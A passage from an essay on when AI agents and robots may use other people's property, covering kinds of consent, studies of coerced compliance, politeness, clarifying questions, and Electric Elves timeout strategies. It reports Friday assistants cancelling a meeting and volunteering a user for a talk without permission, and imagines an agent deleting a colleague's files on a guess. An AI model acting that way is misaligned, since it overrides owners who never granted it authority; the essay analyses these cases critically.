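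A fairer arrangement would put most of the work on the user, who chose the task and benefits from it. Her agent could first finish everything that doesn't involve Tom's files, then check which drafts are his and send him a single list. It could send the list when he is between meetings and give him as long as he likes to answer. If the agent treats silence as a refusal, Tom can ignore the message without losing anything. The user would wait longer for the result and might be left with an untidy drive.

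Developers should share responsibility for limiting questions, because no single user can see how many Tom has already received. A company could limit how many questions its agents send to any one person in a day, across all its users. The limit would also have to cover other companies' agents, and it would require a record of who has been asking Tom for what, which he might dislike more than the questions. Tom could also publish standing permissions, such as letting anyone delete his drafts after a year. That would spare him many questions, but he would have to write rules for other people's convenience, so it should be his choice.

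Making the user pay or wait each time her agent asks a question could backfire. If the agent is free to act on a guess, a higher fee or a longer wait makes guessing more attractive, and Tom gets fewer messages because the agent deletes his drafts without telling him. The fee or wait protects Tom only if the agent may not touch his files without permission, because then the user's alternative to asking is to leave them where they are.

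## When a yes counts as permission

Suppose the agent asks Tom whether it may delete his drafts from the shared drive, and he types "fine". He may have no more use for them. But he may also have agreed because the agent works for his manager and he didn't want to seem difficult, or because he thought "the drafts" meant last year's. The case for asking depends on the person's answer being informed and free, and the agent can't tell from "fine" whether Tom's answer was either.

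### Kinds of consent

In *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) borrow distinctions from tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as trespass and interfering with someone's belongings. The table applies these distinctions to a guest's property.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, express | The owner is willing and says so | She says, "Yes, hang my coat up" |
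| Actual, inferred | The owner is willing and her behaviour shows it | She holds her coat out to the robot |
| Apparent | The owner hasn't agreed, but the agent reasonably believes she has | She leaves a half-full glass by the sink, and the robot empties and washes it |
| Presumed | The agent knows the owner hasn't agreed, but reasonably believes she would | Rain blows in through a window, and the robot moves her coat |
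| Constructive | The law allows a minor act even if the owner objects | A police officer moves her bag out of an accident scene while she protests |
| Reluctant | The owner agrees or stays silent, but would rather refuse | She says "I suppose so" when the robot asks to lend out her umbrella |

For express consent, the robot has to understand the words and work out which act they cover. That can be difficult even when everyone is cooperating. In one example from Sarathy and colleagues, a head waiter says "May I?", a guest extends his arms, and the waiter takes his coat. Neither mentions the coat. The restaurant setting makes the meaning clear, and it also limits the permission, so the guest has not agreed to a pat-down.

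Inferred consent requires the robot to interpret behaviour and notice when it changes. A diner who pushes her plate away probably wants the waiter to take it, but not if she then picks up her fork.

Apparent consent excuses an agent but doesn't make the act right. To rely on it, the robot needs evidence that it reasonably believed the owner had consented. That evidence can come from the owner's behaviour, other people's behaviour or local custom. The robot also needs a record of past objections. If the guest said last time that she likes to finish her wine slowly, the robot can't claim to have misread the glass by the sink.

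Presumed consent matters most when the owner can't answer. It requires evidence of what she would say and a justification for not asking. Constructive consent requires evidence of legal authority, which would rarely be available in household tasks. Reluctant consent may satisfy a court, but Sarathy and colleagues think a considerate person would notice the reluctance and look for an alternative. To do the same, the robot would need to pick up on tone, facial expression or hesitation.

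An owner must also be capable of consenting, and the law may treat young children and people who are drunk as incapable. The six-year-old can say yes to having her drawing thrown away, but she may not understand that she won't get it back.

### Willingness and the spoken word

Sarathy and colleagues treat actual consent as a state of mind, and saying yes as only evidence of it. On this view, Tom did not consent if he was unwilling when he typed "fine". On another view, consent is a public act, so Tom gave permission by typing "fine", whatever he was thinking.

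In *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.* (1891), an American court had to decide whether a ship's passenger had consented to a vaccination. Mary O'Brien stood in line with other passengers waiting to be vaccinated. She told the surgeon that she had already been vaccinated, but when he said she needed it again, she held up her arm and he vaccinated her. She later sued. The court held that her behaviour had indicated consent and that the surgeon was justified, whatever her unexpressed feelings.

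An agent can never be sure it has permission if permission depends only on whether the person is willing, but if saying yes is enough, the agent may act on any yes it manages to extract. A cautious designer can require both a clear yes and no good reason to think the person is unwilling. To apply the second condition, the agent needs to know how often unwilling people say yes.

### How hard it is to refuse a person

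They may do so very often. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) had an experimenter ask university students in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over, so that the experimenter could take them out of the room "to check for some things". Other students in the same laboratory only imagined the request. In a second study, the experimenter told some students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or payment.

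| | Handed over the phone | Imagined the request and said they would |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 97.1% | 27.6% |
| Second study, no notice | 90.4% | 12.2% |
| Second study, with notice | 83.0% | 30.4% |

The experimenters were students in ordinary clothes with little obvious authority, but 100 of the 103 people they asked in the first study complied. Fewer than ten asked why the experimenter wanted the phone, and only two expressed unease or objected. Compliance was similarly high in later experiments, when the researcher asked to search people's bags.

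The notice informed people. About 81 percent of those who heard it knew they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30 percent of those who did not. But it did not make the people who faced the request feel significantly freer. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons, not because they lack information. Refusing can suggest that the other person is untrustworthy or has asked for something improper, and most people would rather hand over the phone than imply that.

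The drop in compliance from 90 to 83 percent was not statistically significant. But each group had only about 50 people, so the real drop could be as large as about 20 percentage points. Most people still complied despite the notice.

These figures show how little a yes can reveal. Suppose that the 27.6 percent who said they would hand over their phones are truly willing, and that all of them say yes when asked. If 97.1 percent of everyone says yes, the chance that a person who says yes is willing is 27.6/97.1, or about 28.4 percent, which is less than one percentage point higher than before asking. The assumption is probably too pessimistic, because some students may have found that they minded less than they expected. But under it, about 96 percent of the unwilling students would say yes. In the earlier example of the daughter's drawing, asking was never the best option once more than 77.5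 percent of the people who should have stopped the robot said yes.

Compliance is high outside the laboratory too. In one six-month period in 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search them, and all but three agreed. When Sommers and Bohns asked 99 people online to guess how many drivers had agreed, the average guess was 65 percent. A designer who relies on intuition to judge how freely people answer may also underestimate how many will say yes.

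### Whether people find it easier to refuse a machine

Some evidence suggests that distance makes refusing easier. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, fewer people followed an experimenter's instructions to give someone electric shocks when he gave the instructions by phone. Roghanizad and Bohns (2017) had people ask strangers to fill in a questionnaire, either face to face or by email. The requests in person were about 34 times as successful.

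Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) gave 27 people the tedious job of renaming computer files. When participants wanted to stop, either a human or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. The robot had less influence, but 46 percent of its group still kept going to the end, compared with 86 percent of the human's group.

How people respond to a robot also depends on what they think it is for. Booth and colleagues (2017) placed a robot outside a locked student dormitory at Harvard and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did so. When the robot carried food and appeared to be making a delivery, 16 of 21 let it in. A plausible errand was enough to persuade most of these students to open a building they shared with many others.

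None of these experiments had a machine ask for a person's own belongings, so it isn't clear how free people would feel to refuse if a robot asked for their phones. That probably depends on who sent the robot. Tom may find it easy to refuse an anonymous pop-up but hard to refuse his manager's agent, because he knows his manager will see his answer.

### When a request carries a claim

In some communities, asking for a thing asserts a claim to it, so a request may not leave the decision with the owner. The anthropologist Nicolas Peterson called this *demand sharing* in a 1993 article of that name, which drew on his fieldwork with Aboriginal people in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia. He observed that much of the sharing among hunter-gatherers happened because somebody asked, whereas earlier writers had often described them as spontaneously generous.

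According to Peterson, need is only part of why people make demands. A demand can also test the state of a relationship, push someone into responding, or make the other person recognise the asker's rights. It can even be a kind of gift, because the asker accepts a position of dependence. Since an open refusal would deny the relationship, people who want to keep something may hide it or lie about having it.

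James Woodburn (1998) argued that among the Hadza of Tanzania, people who receive meat from a large animal are entitled to it and owe the hunter nothing in return, so sharing there is not a form of exchange. Thomas Widlok (2013) shifted attention from demanding a share to having the opportunity to take one. Sitting down near people who are eating can be enough, without saying anything.

Not everyone accepts demand sharing happily, and people in the same community may disagree about whether a particular demand is fair. Jon Altman (2011) traced how the term moved from anthropology into arguments about Australian welfare policy, where some people used it to describe relatives pressing one another for money.

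If the asker already has a claim to the property, for example as a relative of the owner, a yes acknowledges that claim instead of creating a new permission. A robot has no relatives and so no claim of its own, but it may be asking for a user who has one, and the owner will answer with the user in mind.

A robot could also disturb the ways people limit demands. A cousin has to walk over and ask in person, but his robot could visit ten houses in an afternoon. If the robot had a record of who keeps what, like the one COOL builds, the record would include the tobacco in the drawer. If the robot mentioned the tobacco after the owner said he had none, the owner would lose his only polite way of refusing.

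### Polite refusals and polite offers

Many people who refuse never say "no". Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson explain why in *Politeness* (1987), using the idea of *face*, a person's public self-image. People want others to approve of them and also to leave them free to act. A request threatens the owner's freedom, and a refusal threatens the asker's wish for approval. Brown and Levinson estimate how serious such a threat is by adding three things:

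W = D + P + R

A speaker is likely to be more indirect when the total of three terms is greater: the social distance between speaker and listener (D), the listener's power over the speaker (P), and how large an imposition the act is in that culture (R). If Tom wants to refuse his manager, P is high, so he is more likely to give an excuse than a plain no. The formula doesn't include a way to measure the terms, and an agent speaking for someone else has to decide whose distance and power to use.

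Critics have questioned how widely the theory applies. Yoshiko Matsumoto (1988) argued that politeness in Japan has more to do with recognising one's place in relation to others than with protecting an individual from imposition. Anna Wierzbicka (1985) pointed out that English speakers usually phrase requests as questions, while Polish speakers readily use imperatives without sounding rude. An agent that translated its requests word for word could sound brusque in one language and oddly formal in another.

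Refusals also vary by culture. Beebe, Takahashi and Uliss-Weltz (1990) compared how Japanese and American participants turned down requests, invitations and offers. Both groups used apologies and excuses, but the Japanese participants often gave less specific excuses and adjusted their refusals more to the other person's status. In Japanese, a speaker can refuse by saying *chotto* ("a little") and leaving the sentence unfinished, which an agent waiting for the word "no" would miss.

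It would miss ordinary English refusals as well. Celia Kitzinger and Hannah Frith (1999) argued that English speakers normally refuse with a pause, a "well" and a reason, and that listeners understand them. A pause can also signal reluctance when the answer is yes. Roberts, Margutti and Takano (2011) had speakers of American English, Italian and Japanese listen to replies to requests. In all three groups, listeners judged people less willing when the same agreement came after a longer silence. A robot that listens could take the silence into account, but an agent that only receives a click on "Approve" can't tell whether the person hesitated or was just busy with something else.

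People also say yes out of politeness, without meaning to give permission. In the Iranian custom of *taarof*, a host whose guest admires a vase may offer it as a present, and both understand that the guest should decline. A robot that asked to borrow the vase might get the same kind of polite yes. In *We Politely Insist* (2025), Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested five language models on taarof situations and found that they did much worse than native speakers. Newer models may do better, but the robot would also need to know whether this particular host was only being polite.

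### Borrowing a drill

Suppose a user sends his robot to ask a neighbour, "May I borrow your drill until Saturday?" In a block of flats where neighbours often lend tools, the request is harmless because the owner can say she needs the drill this week and nobody will think badly of her.

If the user employs the drill's owner, the robot's request to borrow it puts pressure on her. She may wonder whether refusing will affect her next shift, however friendly the robot sounds. The user could rent a drill instead, or the robot could post a general request that nobody in particular has to answer.

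If the user and the owner are relatives in a community that practises demand sharing, asking for the drill may imply a right to it. The owner may say the drill is broken. The robot should accept this as a refusal even if it heard the drill running that morning.

Finally, the user and the owner may be old friends who have walked in and out of each other's sheds for 20 years. A formal request from a robot could suggest that the friendship has cooled. It might be better for the robot to take the drill and leave a note, or for the user to tell the owner himself.

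A robot that considered only the drill and the wording of the request would treat all four cases alike. It also needs to know the relationship between the user and the owner. The user can describe that relationship, but may misjudge it because they want the drill. An employer, for example, may sincerely believe that his staff feel free to refuse him. So even an agent that knows who the owner is needs to know the norms about asking.

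### When a question makes a bad act seem acceptable

A question can also change what people think is allowed. Listeners normally assume that people ask for information they can use. If someone asks which of two windows to break, listeners will probably conclude that he is willing to break one.

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested this with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a laboratory. Participants first watched a video establishing that one of two computers was running an experiment. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether it would be permissible for the robot to knock over a computer, and whether they thought the robot would consider it permissible. Next, half saw a person tell the robot to inspect "the computer", and the others saw a person tell it to knock "the computer" over. In both videos, the robot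 asked whether the person meant the one on the left or the right. All the participants then answered the same two questions again.

Hearing the robot ask about knocking over a computer made people more likely to think that the robot approved of the act, and more accepting of it themselves. Another group saw the robot ask about an inspection, as a check that clarifying questions in general don't have this effect.

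The robot could have asked this question even if it had a rule against breaking things. Many dialogue systems ask for clarification as soon as a phrase could refer to two objects, and check whether the act is allowed only after they have an answer. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) describes a program that checks first. It simulates each possible meaning of the instruction and discards those that are forbidden or impossible. If several remain, the robot asks which one the person meant. If one remains, the robot says it assumes the person meant that one, and starts. If none remains, it explains why it can't follow the instruction.

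They tested the last case with 80 online participants. In both videos, a person alone in an office tells Pepper to steal "the cash box". With the old program, the robot asks whether the person means the green box or the red one. With the new program, it says it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden. The table gives the *Bayes factor* for each prediction, which is how many times more probable the results are if the prediction is right than if the two videos have the same effect.

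| Prediction about viewers of the refusal | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| They think the robot considers the theft less permissible | 12,924 |
| They find the robot's response more appropriate | 7,691 |
| They rate the robot as more intelligent | 798 |
| They consider the theft less permissible themselves | 18.7 |

The evidence that the question misrepresents the robot is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes people's own views. A Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence, not the size of the effect. Because nobody rated the theft before watching, we can't tell from this experiment whether the question weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal strengthened it. The study with the computers did have earlier ratings, so it is better evidence that the question weakened the norm.

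Both studies supported results that the same laboratory had obtained in 2018 with written dialogues. The agreement across different acts and formats is encouraging, but it is not independent replication. The participants also only watched other people's conversations and gave their ratings immediately afterwards, so these data do not show that a robot's question would make someone more likely to damage a computer later.

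The result suggests that careless clarifying questions are risky when property is involved. If the mother says "throw the drawing away" and there are two on the table, a robot that asks "This one or that one?" may suggest that throwing away a child's drawing needs no permission. The robot should first find out whether the daughter agrees to lose either.

Asking permission may be less risky because it openly leaves the decision to the owner, but it can still offend. Sarathy and colleagues describe a cleaner who tidies a hospital room and throws out a patient's greeting cards along with the empty food containers. They suggest that even asking to clear the cards might be inappropriate because of what the question would reveal about the cleaner's values.

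The new program can also go wrong when it has ruled out all but one meaning of a command. Suppose the mother tells the robot to throw "the notebook" away, and it can see her notebook and a guest's notebook, which it may not touch. The robot would announce that she must mean her own and start throwing it away, although she may have meant a third notebook that it hasn't seen. Jackson and Williams accept that the robot should wait for confirmation when a wrong assumption could do serious damage.

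### Making the answer freer and clearer

The simplest remedy is to tell people that they can refuse, but the evidence that this works is poor. The notice in the phone experiment had at most a modest effect, and in other settings similar words make people more likely to agree. Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual (2000) had someone ask people in a French street for bus fare. Ten percent gave money when simply asked, and 47.5 percent did when also told that they were free to accept or refuse. Christopher Carpenter's 2013 review of 42 studies found that the phrase generally increases compliance. Perhaps people who feel free are more willing to help, in which case their yes is a better sign of permission. But a designer can't assume that the phrase protects the owner.

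A better way to make refusing easy may be to let the owner give an excuse before the robot requests anything. If the robot asks, "Will you be using your drill this week?", she can say yes and the robot can leave without making a request. People do this routinely, but the experiments above did not test it with machines. The question could also trap the owner if the robot treated "no" as permission to take the drill.

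An agent can also act as an intermediary, so the owner doesn't have to refuse the user in person. The experiments with phone calls, email and a robot supervisor suggest that this would help, though none involved borrowing. The benefit depends on what the agent reports. If it tells the manager that Tom refused, Tom is under nearly the same pressure as before. When the agent has asked several people, it could report only that not everyone agreed. This would protect Tom from blame, but the user couldn't clear up a misunderstanding with him.

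Asking in advance gives people time to think. Most of the students who imagined the phone request, with nobody waiting for the phone, said they would refuse. That is close to a test of asking in advance, but their answers committed them to nothing. People can also be too willing in advance. Sommers and Bohns cite experiments in which people overestimated their willingness to dance on a stage when the performance was not imminent. Someone who agrees in March to lend her car in August may feel differently in July, so an early yes shouldn't be final.

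The request should also state what the agent will do, with which thing, for what purpose and until when. When people have left these details out, courts have had to decide what the permission covered. In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), a driver let an officer search his car for drugs, and the officer opened a paper bag on the floor. The US Supreme Court held that the permission covered the bag because a reasonable person would have understood it that way, but suggested that it probably wouldn't have covered breaking open a locked briefcase in the boot. An agent that has to guess what a reasonable person would have understood is relying on custom again. It can avoid much of this guessing by asking, "May I look in the car, including any bags?"

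The answers can be just as specific if the agent can record them. Sarathy and colleagues distinguish a diner who refuses more wine from one who says "not yet" and one who will accept only a particular Malbec. A system that stores only "yes" or "no" would lose the "not yet" and the Malbec condition. They also say a robot should recognise when someone takes back an earlier yes. These are research proposals, and the paper did not test whether people consent more freely to robots that follow them.

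Permission can't always end as soon as the owner withdraws it. If a neighbour wants her ladder back while someone is standing on it, the robot should let the person climb down first. Similarly, in property law, an owner can usually withdraw a simple permission to be on her land, but the visitor gets a reasonable time to leave.

When an act is irreversible, the owner needs time to change her mind before it happens. If the daughter agrees to throw her drawing away, the robot could keep it in a folder for a week and ask her again before the paper collection.

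## When the owner is known but cannot answer

The owner may be asleep, on a plane or in hospital, or may have read the agent's question and not replied. The value-of-information rule assumes that the owner will reply. If they don't, the agent has to decide how long to wait and what it may do in the meantime.

### Five ways to proceed

| Option | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The owner can answer soon, and the delay does little harm | The daughter is asleep, and the paper collection is two days away |
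| Ask a delegate | The owner has given someone else authority over this kind of decision | Tom's out-of-office message names a deputy |
| Take a smaller step | The agent can undo it, and it solves the urgent part of the problem | Move Tom's drafts to an archive instead of deleting them |
| Act on presumed consent | Delay would harm the owner, and she would very probably agree | Carry a travelling neighbour's parcel in from the rain |
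| Abandon the task | The act is permanent, or only the user suffers if the agent does nothing | Leave the neighbour's boards alone and buy others |

Some owners can be interrupted if the question is important enough. A robot shouldn't wake the father at 3 a.m. to ask where the laptop goes, but it should wake him if water is dripping on the laptop and the robot doesn't know whether it can safely unplug the laptop.

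A delegate's authority has limits. Tom's deputy can probably decide which version of a report to keep, but not what happens to Tom's personal notes in the same folder. A delegate's authority can also end when the owner becomes incapacitated, just when the owner needs a delegate. In English and American law, an ordinary power of attorney generally lapses when the owner loses mental capacity, so people who plan ahead sign a special kind that continues.

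Presumed consent is the easiest option to abuse, because the agent supplies the owner's answer itself. It is most convincing when the owner benefits. The neighbour benefits if the robot moves her parcel somewhere dry, and the robot can put it back if it is wrong about her wishes, but she gains nothing from lending her boards for someone else's fence. The presumption also has to be about her in particular, so if she has told people on the street never to touch her deliveries, the robot can't rely on what most neighbours would want.

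### Electric Elves

In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California gave themselves software assistants in a project called Electric Elves. Each person's assistant, called Friday, could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what went wrong when users didn't reply.

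The first version of Friday learned from examples when to ask its user. If the user didn't reply, it waited indefinitely, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted on its own judgement. One user's Friday reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered its user for a talk he didn't want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

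The researchers replaced the fixed limit with *transfer-of-control strategies*, which are sequences of steps planned in advance. Each step either hands the decision to someone, possibly for a limited time, or changes arrangements with other people to allow more time for the decision. For example, Friday might ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no reply comes, ask again, and finally decide by itself.

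To compare strategies, Friday needs to estimate how good each person's decision would be, how likely a reply is at each moment, how the cost of waiting grows, and what it costs to buy time. If the quality of the decisions doesn't change over time, the expected value of asking a person and taking the decision back at time T is:

∫₀ᵀ f(t) × [Q(person) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q(agent) − W(T)]

Here f(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, W(t) is the total loss from waiting until t, and S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by time T. Q is the quality of a decision, including the harm it does if it is wrong. The first term covers replies that arrive by T, and the second covers the case where none does.

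### How long to wait for Tom

An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. A shared drive is nearly full, Tom is travelling, and an agent has to choose which of his old files to delete so that his colleagues can keep working. Tom's choice would be worth 100 and the agent's guess 40, because the agent might delete something he needs. If Tom hasn't replied by the start of an hour, there is a 50 percent chance that he will reply during it. Waiting loses 5 in the first hour, and the hourly loss doubles every hour after that as more people run out of space.

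| Hours the agent waits before deciding itself | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 65.0 |
| 2 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 77.5 |
| 4 | 76.3 |
| 5 | 73.1 |

Waiting another hour gives the agent a 50 percent chance of gaining 60, an expected gain of 30. The delay loses it 5 in the first hour, 10 in the second, 20 in the third and 40 in the fourth, so waiting is worthwhile for the first three hours but not the fourth.

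If the agent waited indefinitely, the expected loss would grow without limit. Each hour is half as likely to be needed as the one before but causes twice the loss, so every hour adds 5 to the expected total. If each hour caused a steady loss of 5 instead, the agent should never stop waiting, because the expected benefit of waiting another hour would always exceed the loss. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting if the chance of a reply stays constant and the loss from waiting doesn't accelerate.

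The agent can also benefit from giving the owner more time to answer. Suppose that after three hours without a reply, it can move its own user's files to another disk. This uses up 20 in value but brings the hourly loss from waiting back down to 5. The agent is then back in its starting position, which is worth 77.5. Subtracting the 20 leaves 57.5, which is better than the 40 it would get by deciding at once. It can't count on doing this repeatedly, because there are only so many files to move, just as a meeting's participants will accept only so many postponements.

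Now suppose Tom's deputy always replies within an hour, with an answer worth 85. The best plan, worth 82.5, is to give Tom one hour and then ask the deputy. Going straight to the deputy is worth 80.

The example's least realistic assumption is that the chance of a reply stays constant. If Tom normally answers within an hour and has been silent for three, he is probably on a plane, and he is less likely to reply in the fourth hour than he was in the first. An agent that ignored this would wait too long.

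### What happened in use

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were postponed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of these changes on their own. Scerri and colleagues report that the earlier failures never recurred.

The best strategy depended heavily on where the user was. People took about five minutes on average to answer at their desks, but about an hour on a handheld device. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking and then deciding was worth 41.9 in the model, compared with 14.8 for deciding immediately. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, both were worth 14.6. Asking, then postponing the meeting if no reply came, and then deciding was worth 7.7. A fixed five-minute limit could not suit both situations.

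The evidence comes from a group of researchers who used their own system, without a comparison group or an objective way to tell whether a decision was the best one available. The model also treats each decision separately, although the researchers point out that a person given many decisions at once is less likely to reply promptly to any of them.

The method is also hard to apply to property, because it compares how good people's decisions are, not whether they have the authority to make them. The person who hadn't replied had chosen to have Friday manage their calendar, but Tom hasn't asked anyone's agent to manage his files. After the three hours, the agent knows no more about what Tom would permit and still has no authority over his files.

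A designer can keep the method but change the last step, so that the agent falls back on the best action it already has permission to take. Some of Friday's users set limits of this sort by forbidding it to move meetings to lunchtime, and others by requiring it to ask in certain situations. If the agent may not delete Tom's files on a guess, and its only alternative is to give up for a value of 0, it should wait four hours instead of three. Its expected value falls from 77.5 to 73.75, a small loss in exchange for ensuring that the agent doesn't delete Tom's files without his answer.

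### Agents that get no reply today

Several recent designs for language-model agents treat silence as a refusal, or at least not as permission. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling what agents do, requires a deferred action to be denied by default when it reaches its time limit. While the action is deferred, any step that depends on it also waits, and the agent continues with the rest. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organisation choose whether an unanswered request ends the action or leaves it on hold.

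In *AutoSwarm* (2026), a design for groups of agents that supervise one another, the question stays open after the time limit and passes to the responsible agent's superior, who can seek clarification or reassign the work. This is sensible when the agent lacks information, but less helpful when it lacks permission, because authority over the agent does not necessarily include authority over Tom's drafts.

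A reply can also come late. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the request so that the agent can do other work, then resumes from the same point once a person approves. *Right to History* (2026) describes software that rechecks the agent's permissions before resuming, since they may have changed during the wait. The second approach is safer for property, but the agent should also check whether the property itself has changed. If Tom says yes on Thursday to a question asked on Monday, he may be thinking of drafts that a colleague has since rewritten.

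Tests of agents provide little evidence about what they do when an owner doesn't answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) studies when an agent should ask, but its simulated user supplies the missing facts whenever the agent asks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring how long people take to acknowledge a handover and what the agent does during the delay. An agent that starts deleting Tom's drafts before he answers is acting without his permission, so such a test should separate agents that ask and wait from those that ask and carry on. *AgentHabit* (2026) makes this distinction when it classifies how agents handle missing information.

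An agent can sometimes tell beforehand that nobody will reply. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a model, calls work "watched" when a person is there to answer questions and "unwatched" otherwise. A job scheduled to start at night is unwatched, so its user should settle foreseeable questions with the owners during the day.

### Managing an absent person's affairs

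Suppose a pipe bursts in the travelling neighbour's kitchen. The user's robot gets in, turns off the water and calls a plumber, whom the user pays. Civil-law systems have a doctrine for this from Roman law, *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another person's affairs without authority. It gives duties to both the helper and the absent owner.

Under the French Civil Code, a helper who knowingly and usefully manages an owner's affairs, while the owner is unaware of it or does not object, must take reasonable care and continue until the owner can take over. The owner must then repay what the helper spent in her interest. German law requires the helper to notify the owner as soon as practicable and to wait for her decision unless delay is dangerous. The owner owes the helper's expenses if the help matched both her interest and her actual or presumed wishes. If the help went against her wishes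 and the helper should have known that, the helper must pay for any resulting damage, even if the work was careful.

A robot could follow the German rule almost unchanged. Under that rule, presumed consent applies only until the owner can answer. The robot should turn off the water, message the neighbour, and let her choose the new floorboards.

Common-law systems such as those of England and most American states are less generous to helpers. If someone mows a neighbour's lawn while she is on holiday and then sends a bill, the neighbour doesn't have to pay. In *Falcke v. Scottish Imperial Insurance* (1886), Lord Justice Bowen wrote that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". There are exceptions. A doctor who treats an unconscious patient can charge for it. In *Great Northern Railway v. Swaffield* (1874), a horse arrived at a station and nobody came to collect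 it, so the railway put it in a stable and recovered the bill from its owner.

The common-law position discourages people from doing unwanted work and charging for it. That practice is a greater danger when agents can do the work cheaply and in bulk. But the position gives the user less reason to pay the plumber. Lawmakers wrote both sets of rules for human helpers. Since a robot can't owe or receive money, a court would presumably look to the user or the company operating it.

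Neither doctrine applies to a robot that takes the neighbour's boards for its user's fence. *Negotiorum gestio* covers people who act on behalf of the absent owner, but the robot is acting for its user.

### Necessity

Sometimes the law lets people use another's property for their own benefit without permission. In November 1904, a sudden storm caught Sylvester Ploof's sloop on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children on board. According to his complaint, he tied up at a dock on Henry Putnam's island, and Putnam's servant cast the boat off. The storm drove the sloop ashore, destroying it and injuring the family. Judge Munson held in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam* (1908) that necessity can justify entering someone's land or interfering with their belongings, and let the claim go ahead. The court ruled on whether the complaint was legally sufficient, before any trial of the facts.

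Necessity is different from presumed consent. Ploof didn't have to show that Putnam would have agreed, and Putnam's servant plainly objected. The justification came from the danger and extends no further, so it doesn't cover an agent whose user wants a fence by the weekend.

The owner may still have a claim to payment. In November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage to it. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910), Judge O'Brien agreed that the crew had acted prudently but held that the shipowner had to pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. He compared this to a starving man, who may take food without guilt but ought to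 pay for it when he can.

Two judges dissented. Judge Lewis thought that a dock owner who contracts with ships accepts the risk of storms, and that the damage was an accident that was nobody's fault. In *Mouse's Case*, an older English case that Munson cites, the owner also bore the loss. A passenger on a barge in a storm threw another man's casket overboard to save everyone's lives, and he didn't have to pay for it. Unlike the dock owner, though, the casket's owner was on the barge and benefited from the sacrifice.

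If *Vincent* is right, whether an agent acted reasonably is a separate question from who should bear the loss. A robot might be justified in breaking a neighbour's window to reach a fire extinguisher, but its user would still owe the neighbour the cost of a new window.

### Consent first or payment afterwards

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gives a general account of when the law should require consent. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants a thing must get the owner's agreement, at a price she accepts. Under a *liability rule*, someone may take or destroy it without her agreement but must pay a value set by an outsider, such as a court. If a thing is *inalienable*, the owner can't sell it even if she wants to. The same house can fall under different rules, since a buyer needs the owner's consent but a government can take the house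 for a road and pay compensation.

"Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" argues that a liability rule makes most sense when bargaining is impractical. In its example, a town would pay up to $10 million for a park on land divided among 1,000 owners, who value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million in total. The sale would benefit everyone, but it may fail because each owner has a reason to hold out for a higher price. Road accidents are a more extreme case, since no driver can negotiate in advance with everyone he might injure.

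An absent owner also makes bargaining difficult, so the argument seems to support a rule of using now and paying later. This would correct a fault in the value-of-information rule, which let the user's gain outweigh the neighbour's loss. If the user must pay for the boards, that loss becomes his own, and his robot has no reason to take boards worth more to the neighbour than the fence is to him.

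But the rule works only if the payment covers what the owner has lost. Calabresi and Melamed concede that a court's valuation can be far too low for an owner with a sentimental attachment. The daughter's drawing has almost no market value, so a robot that followed a liability rule could throw it away and owe almost nothing. Boards are easier to value, but their price may not cover the neighbour's loss if she needed hers on Saturday for a shed.

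The rule also gives the user a reason to prefer that owners be absent. If his robot must ask when the neighbour is at home but may take and pay when she isn't, it can avoid asking by waiting until she leaves. A designer could reduce this incentive by requiring the robot to show that the need arose while she was away and couldn't wait for her return. The rule would then apply in roughly the same cases as necessity. Payment afterwards is easiest to defend for ordinary, replaceable things, such as a few screws taken from a neighbour's shed to hold down a roof in a storm.

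### Silence after notice

An agent could also send a notice with a deadline, such as "I'll delete these drafts on Friday unless you object." If Tom hasn't replied by Friday, the agent might treat his silence as agreement.

There is a reasonable case for treating silence as permission. Tom can stop the deletion with a one-word reply, and if he doesn't mind, he needn't do anything. If only an explicit yes counts, people who never read their messages can block shared work indefinitely, even if they don't object to it. Silence is also some evidence that an owner doesn't object, since people who do have more reason to reply.

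An owner's silence is stronger evidence that she doesn't object when she is more likely to have seen the notice. Suppose that 20 percent of owners would object, that 60 percent see the notice in time, and that only those who see it and object reply. Of every 100 owners, 12 object in time and 88 are silent, including 8 who would have objected if they had seen the notice. A silent owner therefore has about a 9 percent chance of being one who would object. If the owner is in hospital and can't see any messages, her silence is not evidence either way, and the chance remains 20 percent.

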